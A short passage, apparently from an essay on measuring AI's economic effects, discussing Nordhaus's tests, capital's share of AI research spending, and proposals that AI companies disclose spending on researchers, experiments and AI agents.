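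Even 75 points would not satisfy Nordhaus's tests or show that AI had removed the weak links in the wider economy. As evidence of that, economists would look for faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking a similar quantity inside AI companies, the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish their spending on researchers, experiments and AI agents, along with direct measurements of how much a better model speeds up research. They found no public data on how much any AI company spends on running AI agents for its research, one of the numbers most needed to test their condition.
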